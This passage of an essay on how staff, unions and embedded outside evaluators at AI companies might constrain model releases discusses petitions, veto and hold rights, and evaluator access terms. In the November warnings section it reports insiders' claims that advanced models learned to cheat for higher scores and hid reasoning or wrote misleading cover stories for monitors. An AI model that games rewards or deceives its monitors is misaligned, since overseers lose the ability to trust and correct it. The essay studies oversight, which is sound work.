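But the people known to have objected were outsiders. In a reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the draft better; the exchange appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to speak up, which suggests he had not seen many do so. No public account describes a campaign among them, though they may have objected privately. The politics had also changed by late November. A Democratic author of the FRONTIER Act had already proposed letting stronger state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Anthropic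 may simply have moved to the position that was likely to win.

### The warnings of November

On 24 November Mills published the most serious staff warnings so far. Her sources said that researchers had no technical way to control the most advanced unreleased models. They said trial-and-error training had taught these models to cheat for higher scores, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

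Neither company agreed to stop. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements. Anthropic responded to a different proposal, that companies keep their strongest models for internal use, and said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is consistent with what the more worried staff believe, but they would draw a different conclusion.

Both companies kept releasing models that month. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November and began adding a version of Sol to ChatGPT on 23 November, the day before the warnings appeared (Exame, 2026). It had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only seven weeks earlier. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. These were not the unreleased models that Mills's sources at the companies had warned about. But customer demand for each new model helps pay for the next, so that difference would do little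 to reassure people who want training to stop.

The warnings had more effect in Washington. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quoted Representative Greg Casar, who said that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz, who called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act.

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people, some of whom may not have been employees, and nobody knows how many colleagues agree with them. They also had no shared demand. In 2018 Google's staff opposed one specific contract and could see whether the company cancelled it. A demand to "slow down" leaves leaders much more room, since a company can delay one training run by six weeks, release two other models and truthfully say that it has listened.

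### A union at Google DeepMind

A union could give staff a permanent organisation instead of a new letter for each dispute. At Google DeepMind, the union effort grew out of frustration with letters. Nearly 200 employees, about 5% of the total, signed a letter in May 2024 asking the company to end its military contracts, and *Time* reported that some of them had received no meaningful response. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. In May 2026 news reports said members had voted to ask Google to recognise both that union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore its weapons promise, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds.

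British law lets anyone join a union and forbids employers from dismissing them for it. But a vote by members does not oblige Google to negotiate. Google can recognise the unions voluntarily, or the unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can order recognition if enough of the workforce supports it.

Even compulsory recognition would cover only pay, hours and holidays, so Google could refuse to discuss the Pentagon. Strike law is also narrow, protecting strikers only if their dispute is mainly about matters such as their own terms and conditions. A demand that Google cancel a military contract would probably fail that test. A demand for the right to refuse military work is more likely to pass, because it concerns what employers can require of their staff.

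### Whom do the researchers speak for?

Nobody elected these researchers, and if they can stop a company from working with an elected government, critics ask why their judgement should count for more than the voters'. Curi called them a "small cadre" and thought some had become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in setting the terms of debate. They are among the best-paid employees in the world, and most live in a few cities and share a professional culture.

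Employees who sign petitions may not speak for their colleagues. The first 1,000 people to back the pacing petition would have been less than a fifth of Anthropic's 5,300 staff even if they had all worked there, and they were spread over several much larger companies. Some who did not sign may have agreed but feared the consequences. Others, in sales or operations, may think the researchers are putting everyone's jobs and shares at risk. Wide support does not guarantee good judgement. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter that backed Altman in 2023, most of them without having seen the evidence against him.

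The executives the researchers oppose are unelected too, as are the investors. The researchers may be closer to public opinion than their employers are on the speed of AI development, if the midterm elections are any guide, but they may well be further from it on military work.

The objection also applies more strongly to some tactics than to others. An engineer who refuses to work on a drone contract withholds only her own labour, and the government can hire somebody else, as it did after Google left Project Maven. When researchers whom nobody can replace use the threat of leaving to decide which laws their company supports, they exercise power over people who have no say in the matter, even if they are right about the danger.

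## Which rights would make an internal minority a real constraint, and at what cost?

Leaders who receive a petition can choose what to concede and later withdraw those concessions, whereas a formal right would bind them in advance. Because it would also bind them when the dissenters are wrong, the case for each right depends on the problems it might cause as well as those it might prevent.

### Evidence and answers

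The least demanding right is to see test results before executives decide. It would need to cover the raw logs as well as a summary, and guarantee a minimum time to read them, perhaps ten working days. OpenAI lets staff ask for a summary, and Anthropic shows its full Risk Report to at least 200 employees. Leaders could make the right useless by sending the material late, or by labeling the awkward parts too sensitive to share. They could also make the decision in conversation before anyone writes up the results.

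The main drawback is the risk of leaks. If 200 people have a file that describes how a company's safeguards fail, any of them could pass it to a rival or a foreign government. Limiting access to a dozen named readers reduces this risk, but those readers, many of them critics, would become the obvious suspects after a leak.

A published minority opinion would appear beside the company's safety report and give the dissenters' reasons. When the US Federal Reserve sets interest rates, it similarly names the committee members who voted against the decision and states what they preferred. No leading AI company is known to do this for its staff. A company that did could redact the opinion until little remained, or let only its mildest critics write one. Redactions would weaken the dissent less if dissenters could say publicly that the company had cut something and how much the cut mattered, as some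 outside evaluators now can. Company lawyers would dislike the idea, because anyone who later sued could quote the dissent in court.

A right to a written answer makes leaders commit to reasons that other people can check later. The State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both promise dissenters one. Writing it takes executives little time, but they can easily make it worthless by replying after the release or in generalities. A stricter rule would require the answer before the release and make leaders state which facts they dispute and what evidence would change their minds. Later results can disprove an executive's claim that a safeguard will fail in fewer than one attempt in 10,000, but not a statement that the company has carefully considered all concerns.

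### Power to stop a release

Under a temporary hold, an objection from a recognised group would delay a release for a fixed period. OpenAI's duty staff already have a narrow version of this power over training runs. Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model in its own research is different because the wait applies even if nobody objects. Leaders could get round a hold by calling the release a limited preview or by using the model inside the company during the delay. They could also announce the launch date to customers first, so that asking for a delay would embarrass the company.

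A veto can block a decision indefinitely. OpenAI (2023) described a Deployment Safety Board, run jointly with Microsoft, that had to approve any decision by either company to deploy a model above a certain level of ability. GPT-4 was the first such model. The board represented the two companies rather than their dissenters, but it could refuse approval. Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI staff believed this version contained GPT-4. Microsoft disputed his account when the article appeared. If he was right, Microsoft avoided a veto by treating a deployment as a test.

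In June 2026 Amodei proposed giving the government a veto. The Decoder reported that he wanted qualified third parties to test models for four kinds of risk, and an agency modelled on the US aviation regulator to be able to block or withdraw dangerous ones. Leaders can weaken an outside veto by lobbying for a high threshold, and critics accused Anthropic of doing this in the draft bill that leaked four months later.

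A veto also makes it less clear who is responsible for a release. Once a safety group can refuse a release, its silence can look like approval, and executives can blame the group if something goes wrong. A veto also gives outsiders a reason to influence the people who hold it. In Poland's old parliament, a single deputy could end the session and cancel everything it had passed, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so. A rival company or a hostile government would have similar reasons to win over a small group that could halt an American company's best model.

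### Protection and appeal

Objectors need job security and funding to use any of these powers. After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, the official investigators recommended a technical authority inside NASA that would control exceptions to safety requirements. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or programme costs. An AI company could similarly give its safety group a guaranteed budget and require independent directors to approve the dismissal of its members. Leaders could still keep members employed but give them no useful work, or keep the group's computing budget the same while the company grew tenfold.

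Secure jobs can also entrench a minority. A researcher whom nobody can move may lose touch with the newest systems, or come to care more about the group's influence than about its accuracy. A single fixed term of about three years would limit this problem and stop leaders from using reappointment as a reward for compliance.

OpenAI has given Transluce, an outside non-profit research lab, a direct appeal to its independent directors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms on which the lab will examine some of OpenAI's safety tests. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the matter directly to the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI's published policy gives its own employees no such route. An appeal does little good if the directors hear only the executives' version of the facts or never reply.

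Direct contact with a regulator is the hardest right for leaders to withdraw, at least where a statute grants it. They can still lobby to narrow the statute or frighten staff with leak inquiries. A drawback is that managers who expect every draft to reach a state attorney general may write less down and invite fewer people to meetings.

### Twenty releases a year

Suppose a company makes 20 releases a year, including updates, and one of them is unsafe. A recognised minority of its safety staff objects to 80% of unsafe releases and 15% of safe ones. In an average year the group makes 0.8 justified objections (80% of 1) and 2.85 mistaken ones (15% of 19), so about 22% of its objections are justified.

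The group is still useful. It catches four-fifths of the dangerous releases, and a release it objects to has a 22% chance of being unsafe, compared with 5% for releases overall. But nearly four in five of its objections are mistaken, because safe releases are so much more common. Executives may therefore stop listening, and they would then let through each year's unsafe release.

A veto would stop every release the group objects to. Under a two-week hold, an outside reviewer would decide whether to uphold the objection. If the reviewer upheld 75% of justified objections and 10% of mistaken ones, then each year the company would stop 0.6 unsafe releases and about 0.29 safe ones, and the holds would cause a total of 7.3 weeks of delay.

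Over five years, the veto would stop one more unsafe release than the hold, along with about 13 more safe ones. If we ignore the two-week delays, the veto is better only if one unsafe release would do more harm than stopping about 13 safe ones. That is probably true if "unsafe" means that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if it means that the model sometimes misreports its work to business customers.

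The results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the two columns of objections also show what a veto would stop.

| Assumption changed | Justified objections a year | Mistaken objections a year | Share justified | Unsafe releases stopped after review | Safe releases stopped after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 2.85 | 22% | 0.6 | 0.29 |
| Group objects to 5% of safe releases | 0.8 | 0.95 | 46% | 0.6 | 0.10 |
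| Group objects to 30% of safe releases | 0.8 | 5.7 | 12% | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| Group objects to 50% of unsafe releases | 0.5 | 2.85 | 15% | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Four of the 20 releases are unsafe | 3.2 | 2.4 | 57% | 2.4 | 0.24 |
| Reviewer upholds half of all objections | 0.8 | 2.85 | 22% | 0.4 | 1.43 |

If a group wants leaders to believe its objections, it should work hardest on reducing false alarms. If it caught every unsafe release but kept its false alarm rate at 15%, only 26% of its objections would be justified. Cutting that rate to 5% instead would raise the share to 46%. The quality of the review matters as much as reducing false alarms. A reviewer who upholds half of all objections regardless of merit stops fewer releases than a veto would, but the stopped releases are no more likely to be unsafe.

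The rates would also change with the rules. Because a hold only delays a release, the group might use it more freely than a veto. If it objected to 30% of safe releases, the holds would add up to 13 weeks a year. The company could limit the group to three holds a year, but a group that had used all three by September could not delay a dangerous release in October. A veto might make the group more careful, or it might lead executives to hide evidence from the group. No AI company has published the records needed to estimate the real rates.

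Two weeks is also very little time for a reviewer who doesn't know the company's systems. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site at OpenAI, over three visits. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the investigators, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A reviewer who already knew the systems could work faster, which is one argument for admitting evaluators before a dispute begins.

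### Outside evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators in Anthropic, with access comparable to an employee's, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 29 September six companies signed the voluntary White House accord. In it they promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

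Anthropic has kept its promise more fully so far. In October it admitted a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described METR's terms and the more limited terms for SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations, including Transluce and Apollo Research, a lab that tests whether models work covertly against their developers.

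| Evaluator | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models and records | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
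| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with a handful of models and selected tests | Its own report, without results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's terms at Anthropic are a real advance on those for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Anthropic still keeps customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of its models off limits.

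OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and METR's first assessment at OpenAI covers only one large training run. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but still welcomes the pilots as credible work that nobody had forced OpenAI to accept. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these relationships and that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet. OpenAI and Transluce have agreed on a longer assessment in early 2027, which OpenAI says will include information on how test results affect release decisions.

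The evaluators' independence varies too. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. But it pays one of its evaluators, the consultancy Accenture, and has run a joint business group with it since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* noted that a group of evaluators had publicly argued against such commercial ties. Goodfire, the fourth organisation at OpenAI, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought made it look more like a contractor. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Refusing payment removes one conflict of interest but leaves open who will fund the evaluators, a problem that Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised in CNBC's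 *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

No embedded evaluator is known to have the power to delay a release. Evaluators' influence comes from what they can publish and from the company's wish to keep their names on its safety work. A respected evaluator could threaten to leave and explain why. But the company chooses its evaluators, so it could then invite a more accommodating one.

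### Can evaluators replace internal dissenters?

Evaluators have some advantages over staff. They can publish under their own names, and they don't lose unvested shares by reporting a bad finding. But a company's systems are too large for a few evaluators to search without help. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the radio network that employees "help you find your blind spots". She objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss problems.

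OpenAI's rules make that help hard to give. If an employee outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Either way, the company learns who wanted to talk, so an employee who fears retaliation gets little protection. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews.

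Apollo is also limited in how it can use what it hears. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that OpenAI switched off a monitoring system for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it finds proof in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms it. If the logs are outside Apollo's agreed access and OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined and how that limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule has a fair purpose, because a casual remark may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over which of its employees' warnings reach the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

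Evaluators therefore depend on internal dissenters more than they replace them. Korbak argued inside OpenAI for METR to get more access, and a company without people like him would probably give evaluators less. Dissenters benefit too. An employee can cite an evaluator's published finding without leaking anything, and the directors on OpenAI's safety committee will receive Transluce's complete report even if the public sees a redacted one. The October dismissals may have weakened this cooperation if staff are now wary of talking to outsiders.

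Neither group can be sure of being right. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from a test about how a model will behave in other settings. An outside reviewer may therefore share the internal minority's blind spots, and the review would then be much less accurate than the example above assumes.

### Who decides which minorities count?

If leaders choose who holds these rights, they can choose critics who cause them little trouble. Elections would reduce that danger, but an ordinary majority vote could shut the minority out. Suppose 200 safety staff elect five representatives, and 40 of them think the company is moving too fast. If a majority vote decides each seat, the other 160 can fill all five. Under the single transferable vote, people rank the candidates and anyone who reaches a quota wins a seat. The quota here would be 34, so the 40 could be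 sure of one seat if they all ranked their own candidates first. Leaders could still dilute the group by counting another 100 people as safety staff, which would raise the quota to 51.

A fair rule also can't depend on whether the group favours caution. Employees who think the company tests too much, or who want more military work, could claim the same recognition and use it to undermine a safety report. The company could reasonably give any sizeable group the right to publish an opinion and receive a written answer, because a mistaken opinion does limited harm. It has more reason to reserve holds for people who have examined the evidence, and to let someone other than the executives decide who qualifies. OpenAI's foundation or Anthropic's trust could make that decision, although neither was set up to do so.
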